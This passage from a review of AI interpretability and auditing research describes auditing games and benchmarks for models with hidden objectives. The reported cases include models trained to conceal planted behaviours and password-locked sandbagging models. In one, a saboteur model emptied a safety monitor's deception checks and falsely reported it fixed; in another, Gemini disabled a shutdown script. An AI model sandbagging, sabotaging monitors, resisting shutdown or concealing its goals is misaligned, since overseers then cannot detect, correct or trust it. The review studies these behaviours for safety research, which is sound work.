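Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three received its weights and samples of its training data, including 4.5 million text sequences, about 450 of which discussed the biases. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send the model prompts through an API. One of the five held-out biases led the model to add a verse about the poem itself to its poems. To win, a team had to explain this bias and list more than 90 per cent of the others.

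Marks and colleagues timed each team until it discovered that the model knew about the fictional biases, after which listing the biases was easy.

| Team | Access | Route | Hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | Examined features active on a sentence about worrying AI behaviour | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Collected odd behaviours, then examined related features | 11 | 31 |
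| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | Questioned the model, then searched the data for terms it had used | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | API only | Questioned the model and never found the objective | 14+ | 70+ |

Team 1 was a single auditor who worked middle-out. The game's instructions mentioned "potentially concerning" behaviours, so the auditor gave the model a sentence about an AI with such behaviours and looked at which SAE features were active at the full stop. After checking almost 200 features, the auditor found one whose strongest examples in the training data were documents about reward-model biases. Checking the word just before the full stop would have turned up the feature much sooner. The auditor didn't have to trace the feature's causes or effects inside the network, because the answer was in the documents.

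Team 2 started from the model's outputs. Its members chatted with the model, noted its oddities and found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film. Similar features led the team to some training examples in which the researchers had accidentally left traces of hidden reasoning, and these helped the team get more information out of the model. The team then wrote a prompt listing the odd behaviours it had found. The eighth most active feature on that prompt was one for reward-model biases.

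Team 3 used elicitation techniques that lead a model to write things it would normally withhold. The team noticed mentions of reward models and an Oxford study among hundreds of responses. They were about to search the training data for these terms when they found the documents by accident, through an invented name that the model that wrote them had used repeatedly.

Team 4 identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. It sometimes came close, as when the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But without the training data, the team couldn't rule out that someone had directly trained the model to show each odd behaviour.

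### Strategy, luck and access to training data

Team 1, which started from internal features, was seven times as fast as Team 2, which started from odd behaviour, but the way the teams were divided would have produced a gap even if everyone had used the same strategy. The two teams began as one. An auditor in New York solved the game before most of the team's members in California were awake, and the organisers then split the team so that the others could continue. Team 1's time is therefore the fastest result from the original group, and Team 2 consists of the remaining members.

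Team 3 beat Team 2 without using SAEs, which makes it hard to credit SAEs for a team's success. The teams also differed in size and background, and each approach was tried only once.

The evidence is stronger that access to training data mattered. All three successful teams found the answer in the same few hundred documents. Team 3 had the model's weights but in practice only exchanged text with the model, as Team 4 did, so the main difference in access between these two teams was the training data. The teams also had different members, but Team 4 spent at least seven times as many researcher-hours as Team 3.

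Marks and colleagues later found that Team 1 could have succeeded without the audited model. They put the auditor's sentence into a small search system that ranks texts by similarity of meaning, and one of the documents ranked 20th. Team 1's success therefore isn't evidence that SAEs reveal information a model has learned but doesn't state in its outputs.

Other tests favoured the SAEs. When the query was an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate, the search usually failed to find the documents, but features active on such examples did lead to them. In 100 ordinary chats, 83 features were active more than 90 per cent of the time on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and two of them represented reward-model biases. An auditor could start there without suspecting anything in particular and read only 83 descriptions. However, the researchers thought to check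 the marker only after noticing that a bias feature was often active on it.

The researchers also tried something closer to output-first tracing. Starting from an odd answer, they steered with one feature at a time and ranked the features by how much each changed the probability of that answer. This surfaced the bias features for both trained and held-out behaviours. But it worked well only when they steered strongly and ignored the sign of each effect, which was often the opposite of what they expected. They chose these settings already knowing what the method should find, and they are unsure whether the settings would work elsewhere.

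### Tracing the objective from a known answer

Anthropic's interpretability researchers built attribution graphs for the same kind of model. These graphs map how features influence one another, and the researchers had already used them to study how Claude rhymes and adds. They trained a dictionary of 10 million features on ordinary text and the documents about the biases, but not on chats. One feature was active almost exclusively on text about the Oxford study or its biases, but it was also active in all 100 short chats they tried. When they removed the chat formatting, it was active in only one of 100. Training had apparently tied the biases to the assistant's role.

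The researchers then traced back from three answers in which the bias was already obvious. One was a poem with the extra verse, which the model added to about 85 per cent of its poems. In the graph, features for the chat format activated the bias features. The bias features and features for poetry together activated features for adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent.

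Another answer listed law schools and then advised the user to call the emergency number if they witnessed a crime. From the point just before this advice, the model normally gave it 42 per cent of the time and urged the user to vote 56 per cent of the time. With the bias features suppressed, these figures fell to 6 per cent and zero.

The third answer recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, a bias the model had been directly trained to exploit. The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Features for herbs and other ingredients promoted "chocolate" more strongly through routes that bypassed the bias features, although suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". The model had therefore learned a specific habit about recipes as well as the general objective. A list of the model's odd answers would not have separated the two, and an auditor who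 traced only the chocolate answer might have missed the general objective.

This is good evidence that output-first tracing can explain a planted objective, but not that it can discover one. The researchers knew the objective and had already found the bias features when they chose which answers to trace. Their dictionary's training data also included the documents. An auditor who didn't know the objective could have started from the extra verse, which was hard to miss, but nobody tested how long the rest of the investigation would have taken.

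### A replication that conceals its objective better

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and released the model. Elicitation worked at first, and two of the techniques got information out of the original model in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples. After they trained the model to resist elicitation, it almost never revealed the objective, so Team 3's route might have failed on this version.

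An SAE made for the original Llama, and never trained on the documents, gave a possible lead. One of its 20 most active features on the assistant's tokens became active when the model exploited a bias. The feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor could easily have overlooked it. The researchers ran no blind game and don't know whether finding the feature would have led anyone to the objective.

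### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Games with human auditors are slow, and an auditor who knows the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor and 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B as targets. The versions cover 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations, quietly favouring Russia's interests and criticising AI regulation. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method for each way of planting, which gives four versions per behaviour.

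In a blog post on the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before concealment training, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51 per cent of test prompts and models trained on conversations to about 9 per cent. The stronger method of concealment training reduced these rates to about 2 and 1 per cent.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of target model and tool.

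| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automated batches of text completions | 58.0% |
| Two other automated elicitation tools | 53.2% and 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, operated by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the target model's internals. For each, a second model wrote up to 100 varied inputs, ran the target on them and returned the results. When the agent had to apply the same techniques itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

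The five tools that did use internals were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. They helped mainly on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, where the success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to an average of 46.9 per cent. On models trained on conversations with the same concealment method, the average barely changed. With the stronger method, the average was lower than with chat alone, by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. SAEs and the logit lens added little in any group, while activation oracles and one kind of steering did best.

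The tools' results differed greatly between some models. With chat alone, the agent found one model's opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs. SAE features about governance and regulation led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two automated elicitation tools. No internal tool helped with models that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. But when one elicitation tool got these models to write users' messages, they wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. This clue helped the agent succeed in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

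### Why useful evidence didn't always help

The researchers also judged the tools' output without an agent, for example by asking a model that knew the planted behaviour whether the output pointed to it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three explanations.

The agent often didn't use the tools it had, and never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. On the document-trained models whose behaviour the automated version of the tool reliably revealed, the agent found that behaviour only about 15 per cent of the time when it had to operate the tool itself.

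Some tools led the agent away from better lines of enquiry. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults. When it had summaries from the other automated auditor, it tested the target about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of these runs, it used its tests to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised with chat alone. The summaries helped with some behaviours. The agent recognised deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

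The agent also had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. An SAE feature for the input and output formats of programming contests was active, an obvious clue to someone who knows the answer, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Measuring only whether a tool's output contains the right clue will therefore overestimate how much the tool helps an auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues found that automating a technique mattered as much as the technique itself, and they note that this may change as agents become more capable. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 may not hold for a stronger auditor.

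The benchmark doesn't compare the three strategies, because SAEs, oracles and the logit lens all started from the middle of the network. The agent could test a hypothesis only by chatting with the model again. It had no tool for tracing what produced a feature or what the feature changed, for tracing a circuit back from an output, or for building one up from the input. The internal readings came from 50 fixed, general prompts, so a behaviour with a narrow trigger may not show up in them. All 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent could make ten guesses, so the success rates include no penalty for false alarms.

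### Sandbagging models among harmless ones

False alarms were the main problem in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models and another had to say which were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, gave a weaker model's answers on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were harmless, but the first team gave two of them odd habits to mislead the auditors. The auditors had all the models' weights but no training data.

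The auditors spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompting and probes, and classified one model in five correctly. They rated all three harmless models more than 90 per cent likely to be sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Tossing a coin for each model would have done better on average. One of the harmless models, Yew, was a copy of a small model the auditors already had for reference, with extra layers that did nothing. They expected a model of Yew's size to be more capable, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious.

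The best evidence in this phase came from the middle of the network. The auditors trained probes to distinguish honest from dishonest statements, and the probes gave clearly raised readings for Cedar on many tests. But the probes also responded to double negatives, which the other team had trained into Oak and the harmless model Baobab. For Maple, another harmless model, the readings looked high only because the auditors had compared them with too small a sample of ordinary conversations. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on the reading for Cedar. Looking more closely at which tokens the probes responded to might have made them more confident, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that it could have produced indisputable evidence.

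In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could also fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer restored Cedar's hidden abilities, and the auditors changed their verdict on it. They also cleared Maple but lost confidence in their correct verdict on Oak, which left them with two right out of five. They ran out of time to try the method on the hacking tasks where Oak underperformed. Later analysis showed that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the size of a gain doesn't reliably show how much a model was hiding. The same training improved Baobab's science score by ten points, which kept the auditors suspicious of a harmless model.

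The researchers tried SAEs only after the game. They found some suspicious features but couldn't tell whether these would have helped blind auditors avoid false alarms. In an easier trial game, where the harmless models had no misleading habits, the auditors raised no false alarms and caught one of two sandbagging models. The two games involved only ten models and one team of auditors, too few for a reliable error rate, but the results show how much a success rate can depend on the harmless models in the comparison.

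### Saboteurs that did not hide

Internal tools are useful only if they find something that reading the model's outputs would miss. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) give a baseline for flaws that a model does not try to conceal. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and a human auditor had two hours to reach a verdict on all five.

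He classified all of them correctly without using the models' internals. He put the chance that a model was a saboteur above 97 per cent for each actual saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model. In one blatant case, a saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It made the functions that look for deception and self-preservation return empty lists, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

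The automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs in its report and average scores. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of them, partly because the harmless versions also misbehaved more than the released model. The human succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 had also failed to use the available evidence on the 56 models.

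Treutlein and colleagues didn't train the saboteur models to hide their behaviour or recognise tests, which they say would make the game harder. Their result therefore sets a minimum standard. An auditor with good test scenarios and two hours may not need interpretability to find misconduct that a model doesn't hide.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Someone who plants a flaw usually trains a finished model on a large amount of text about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this leaves traces that ordinary training does not. In a form of model diffing, they ran models from before and after such training on the same 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations, δ, at each of the first five tokens. δ contained information about the planted subject even though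 the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, converting δ into tokens gave words such as "culinary", and steering with δ made the model bring baking into unrelated answers. An agent given this information and five prompts identified the general subject of the training in 91 per cent of 33 models, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that could only chat, even with 50 prompts.

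The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time. Removing δ made the models worse at predicting the planted text and, in two of three cases, better at predicting ordinary text. The broad training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot left little or no such trace. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the narrow training data removed most of the trace, and no agent then averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the planted subject. However, the mixing sometimes weakened the planted beliefs too.

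This could help explain the results on the 56 models, where internal tools helped mainly on the models trained on documents. All of those documents described the planted behaviour, whereas half of the conversations used to plant behaviours in other models were ordinary. The tools may therefore have been detecting a side effect of the planting. The two kinds of training also differ in other ways, and nobody has isolated the effect of this difference.

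Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the effect of the planting method more directly. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Four internal tools still revealed quirks much more easily in some models than in others, depending on the training method, the quirk and the underlying model. A more realistic method, which worked the quirk into one of a model's original training stages, often made the quirk harder to find. Training a fresh model on the answers of one that had the quirk usually made it much harder to find. The main results exclude SAEs because they gave too little valid signal.

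On this evidence, the games make internal tools look better than they are. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives reason to suspect that they sometimes make the tools look worse, because planting a flaw can damage the model. In 19 of the models with harmless quirks, the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76, where the maximum is 1). A tool that fails on a badly made model might therefore succeed on a realistic one.

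They also planted three medical biases, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 models. All three internal tools improved the agent's results on the racial bias, but steering worsened its results on a bias about age. In models with the racial bias, keeping more medical knowledge correlated with revealing more about the bias internally, while in models with a bias about women, keeping more of the ability to chat correlated with revealing less.

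Planted flaws also differ from natural ones in what the training data contains and how the model hides them. Marks and colleagues note that their training documents stated the objective outright, which made it easier to find, while real training data may never mention a model's objective. But they also trained their model to keep the objective secret, and a natural flaw might be less well hidden. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about sandbagging. Their model had no need to reason in writing about underperforming, but a model that decided for itself to underperform might do so and give itself away. It might also adapt to the auditors and be harder to catch. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

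Auditors can sometimes check their explanation of a natural flaw. Anthropic, for example, confirmed its explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian by finding the faulty training examples. But nobody knows how many natural flaws a model has, so cases like this can't show how many an auditor misses.

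## The arguments over where to start

No auditing game has assigned analysts to a strategy. The most direct comparison of starting points involved people reading software binaries, and it found no significant difference. Researchers therefore argue mostly from track records and from analogies with other complex systems, especially the brain.

### Building up from small parts

An analyst who looks for a particular mechanism may seem to find it even when it is not there. This worry motivates much bottom-up research, according to *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024). Earlier researchers had matched concepts of their own choosing to parts of a network, and some of their findings were misleading because other mechanisms could have produced the same observations. Olah proposed studying models "without a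 priori theories" instead. In this approach, the analyst divides the network into the smallest possible parts, works out what each one does, and builds up to an explanation of the network's behaviour.

Sharkey and colleagues add that networks may use concepts people would not think to look for. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 are a harmless example, but a dangerous mechanism could also depend on such a concept.

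Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) took the same approach in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, beginning with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers. They hoped to find simple patterns that would reappear in larger models. At least one of these, the induction head, is also part of the circuit GPT-2 uses to identify indirect objects.

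Vilas and colleagues reply that bottom-up work has assumptions too. Researchers must choose which parts to examine, what to change and which responses to measure, and a person usually decides what each part means. Researchers who start with small networks also assume that their methods will work on large ones. Stating these assumptions lets analysts test them, which they probably won't do if they claim to have none.

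Many researchers switched from neurons to SAEs as their choice of parts because they assumed that networks use superposition. In late 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the original evidence for this. He had helped to find the best-known example, in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car signal across dog neurons, but he now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements and calls the result "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand". In its last layer, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

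Cammarata also reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model. When each neuron's positive and negative activations were counted separately, about 90 per cent had one main job and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some support from a different test in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this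 neuron doesn't mention John, so an analyst who relied on it would have missed the link between the two cases.

If these results hold up, building from small parts will be easier than most researchers thought, because the analyst can study the network's own neurons without training a dictionary first. But understanding the parts isn't enough to understand how they work together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) points out that even perfect features would have to communicate through a residual stream too narrow to keep them all separate. This may be why features that are never active together can still have large weights between them. Analysts could also still overlook rare behaviour, such as a hidden trigger. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neurons are generally easy to describe,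 but one of its examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second use for "tornado".

### Starting from high-level representations

Zou and colleagues draw on "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that knowing the laws that govern a system's parts is not enough to explain the whole. On this view, researchers who want to understand honesty in a language model should study the model's representation of honesty directly, as meteorologists study a storm without following each molecule of air.

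Zou and colleagues also doubt that circuits could fully explain a network, even in principle. Some image classifiers keep working when researchers remove entire layers, and language models are similarly robust. They consider this robustness incompatible with an explanation based purely on circuits. But by analysing a circuit in GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found backup heads, which take over when other heads are disabled, so a network can have circuits and still survive damage to them.

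The practical argument is stronger. Working only with a model's representations, Zou and colleagues raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over its ordinary answers. They didn't have to explain how the model produced its answers.

Dan Hendrycks, who worked on that study, and Laura Hiscott (2025) extended the criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that large models are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and that a person could not hold a full explanation of one in mind. They also say that saliency maps (pictures of the parts of an input that seem to matter most), feature visualisation and SAEs each raised hopes and then disappointed. They recommend working from representations instead.

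The argument about size is weaker against explaining one behaviour than against explaining a whole model. For example, Cammarata and colleagues' description of the curve circuit was much shorter than the circuit's list of parameters. Starting from representations has a mixed record too. In the sandbagging game, the auditors didn't trust their probes for dishonesty enough to act on a correct reading.

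This approach also does not remove the problem of unfamiliar concepts. Zou and colleagues avoid human labels by using unlabelled text or text that the model writes itself, partly in the hope of finding concepts beyond human knowledge. But their prompts for finding a concept ask the model to consider how much of that concept a text contains, so someone has to name the concept first.

### Combining levels of analysis

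Vilas and colleagues, like He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), want interpretability researchers to adopt a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr. He, Achterberg and colleagues explain its three levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the machine adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from right to left and carry when a sum reaches ten. At the implementation level, gears or transistors carry out those steps. Someone who knows only the gears may not realise that the machine is adding, and knowing that it adds isn't enough to tell which method it uses.

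He and colleagues apply the same levels to deception. The computational questions include what counts as lying for an AI system and when a model does it. The algorithmic questions include how the model represents the truth and its intention to deceive, and how the two combine to produce an answer. At the implementation level, the analyst asks which layers and attention heads carry out these steps. He and colleagues think interpretability researchers have concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational questions.

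Findings at one level can narrow the search at another. Vilas and colleagues give the example of speech research, where neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved but understood what each part did much better once they had proposed the steps that speech processing requires.

Both papers cite neuroscience to warn against starting only with the smallest parts. Scientists mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. According to Vilas and colleagues, critics say larger projects to map the human brain's connections also promised too much.

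An interpretability researcher could object that a wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines a brain's activity, such as the strength of each connection. In an artificial network, the analyst can read every weight and record every activation, and this fuller data might be enough to explain how the network works. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had already tested a version of this idea on a computer chip.

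### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in early home computers and game consoles. Enthusiasts had reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections from photographs, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the whole chip and record the activity of every transistor. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

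They first disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started, much as interpretability researchers ablate neurons. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling a transistor from a smaller, third group stopped only one or two of the games. An analyst could have called one that stopped only *Donkey Kong* a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

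That label would be wrong. Suppose a transistor carries a 1 into the highest digit of a sum, and during the test only *Donkey Kong* adds numbers large enough to need it. Disabling the transistor would stop only that game, even though the transistor would do the same arithmetic for any program that added large numbers. The game is stored outside the processor, so no transistor is specifically for playing it.

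Jonas and Kording also looked at what individual transistors responded to. The activity of some varied with the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen, although these transistors had no direct role in setting brightness. They also averaged activity over regions of the chip, looked for signs that one region influenced another, and searched for patterns shared by many transistors. Some of the shared patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that controls reading from and writing to memory, but someone who didn't already know the chip's design would have had trouble recognising these parts of it.

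The analyses found plenty of structure, but none revealed how the processor is organised, even though the data were complete and nearly free of noise. A useful explanation would have described how the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, moves numbers between small stores called registers and combines them in an arithmetic unit.

The study is strong evidence that complete data is not enough, but it doesn't show that one starting point is better than another. Disabling transistors to see which games fail is output-first work, looking for patterns of activity is closer to middle-out work, and analysing the wiring starts with the small parts. All three methods suffered because they were used without a hypothesis about what the chip computes. Alex's first attempts to read the middle of Jane Street's network had the same problem.

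Jonas and Kording tested only standard methods on the chip. An engineer could have run short programs that each used one instruction and compared the chip's activity, much as interpretability researchers compare matched prompts. A trained network may also lack the chip's neat design, as the transformer in Casper's second challenge did. Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on systems that people already understand, as safety researchers now do when they plant flaws in models.

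### Google DeepMind's rule of trying simple methods first

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed choosing the problem first and the method second. They had been disappointed by the field's progress, including their own, and no longer aimed to reverse engineer networks completely. The obstacles they list include self-repair and the persistent errors of SAEs. Newer models also use tools and act over many turns, so the computation an analyst has to explain is much more complicated.

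The team now chooses a goal that matters for safety and a "proxy task", a measurable version of that goal on a current model. If the goal is to stop models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in one existing model. The researchers start with methods that take little effort, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and develop new methods only if these fail.

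In one of their investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. They found the cause without examining any activations. The best tools in AuditBench didn't use the models' internals either.

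The team's experience with SAEs shows why it wants practical tests. The researchers expected classifiers built from SAE features to work better than other probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Google DeepMind still recommends SAEs for discovering things nobody suspected. When an analyst already knows what to study, the team thinks it is usually better to build a dataset for it. This resolves part of the dispute between Olah and Zou, because the better starting point depends on whether the analyst already knows what to study.

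Yogesh's 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objected that this approach measures results but loses understanding. He imagines two scoreboards, one for learning how a model works and one for improving a chosen metric, and argues that in practice the metric takes priority. Working with activations takes researchers extra effort, but others judge their work against simpler methods that don't require it. A finding that teaches researchers something about the model but doesn't beat those methods then looks like a failure.

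Yogesh's main example is the natural language autoencoder. An analyst can't trace which part of an activation produced a given explanation, so the method offers little mechanistic understanding. Because its explanations also contain fabrications, Yogesh doubts that it will make a reliable safety monitor. His view is too pessimistic about its use in investigations, where researchers can check the explanations in other ways, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian.

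Google DeepMind's team replies that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, an analyst can predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a behaviour, or try to discover an objective that someone else has planted. The team also accepts that undirected research may lead to important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But they argue that the field already does too much of it, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work.

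The objection has more force when the metric is ambiguous. Google DeepMind's leading example of success is an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed representations of tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misconduct rose, but that result alone can't establish whether the suppression revealed what Claude would do outside a test or created a new fault. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty. Doing so requires some understanding of the mechanism, though not of the whole network.

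### Anthropic's shift in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies how models think at several levels of abstraction, which is close to what He and colleagues had recommended.

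Lindsey gives several reasons. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is becoming practical. Monitors based on such tools already run in Anthropic's production systems, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Alignment training often generalises poorly, and the team wants to predict its effects better.

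Another reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate such incidents, Anthropic needs to know why the model acted as it did, and the model's own account may be incomplete.

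Both companies now prefer partial explanations that help with a current problem, but Anthropic's reasons point to a weakness in trying the simplest methods first. Reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning worked because the model's confusion was visible in it. If a model worked through the same conflict without writing it down, the investigator would have much less to read. Starting with the written reasoning would still take little effort, but finding nothing suspicious would be weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

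### Evidence, goals and words

Some of these disagreements are only about words, such as whether to call Zou and colleagues' middle-out method "top-down". Vilas and colleagues note that top-down and bottom-up researchers both study mechanisms, which makes "mechanistic interpretability" a confusing name for the work of only one group. Google DeepMind says its new approach isn't really mechanistic interpretability, and that the name doesn't matter.

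Other disputes come from different goals. Someone who wants assurance has to show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, which requires an account of nearly everything that could affect its behaviour. This is the strongest reason to attempt a full explanation. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. If Nanda is right, interpretability alone can't provide assurance, wherever the analyst starts.

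Detection requires less, because an auditor can find a hidden objective through one suspicious feature without understanding the rest of the model. The fastest team in Anthropic's auditing game did this. Repair requires an intervention that removes the fault without causing another. Steering may achieve this before anyone can explain why it works, which suits the approach of Zou and colleagues, but a fix that nobody understands may fail in untested situations. Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism is therefore most persuasive against the hope of complete assurance, and Yogesh's against treating a successful intervention as an explanation.

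The remaining disagreements are about evidence, and experiments could settle some of them. Researchers could give one group of auditors a model's neurons and another group an SAE for the same model, then compare how often each group finds a planted flaw. They could also plant the same flaw in models that reveal more or less of their reasoning, to find out when reading that reasoning stops being a good first step. Sharkey and colleagues' concern about unfamiliar concepts is harder to test, because a researcher who plants a concept already knows what it is. A partial test would use concepts that a network has learned on its own and its auditors have never encountered.
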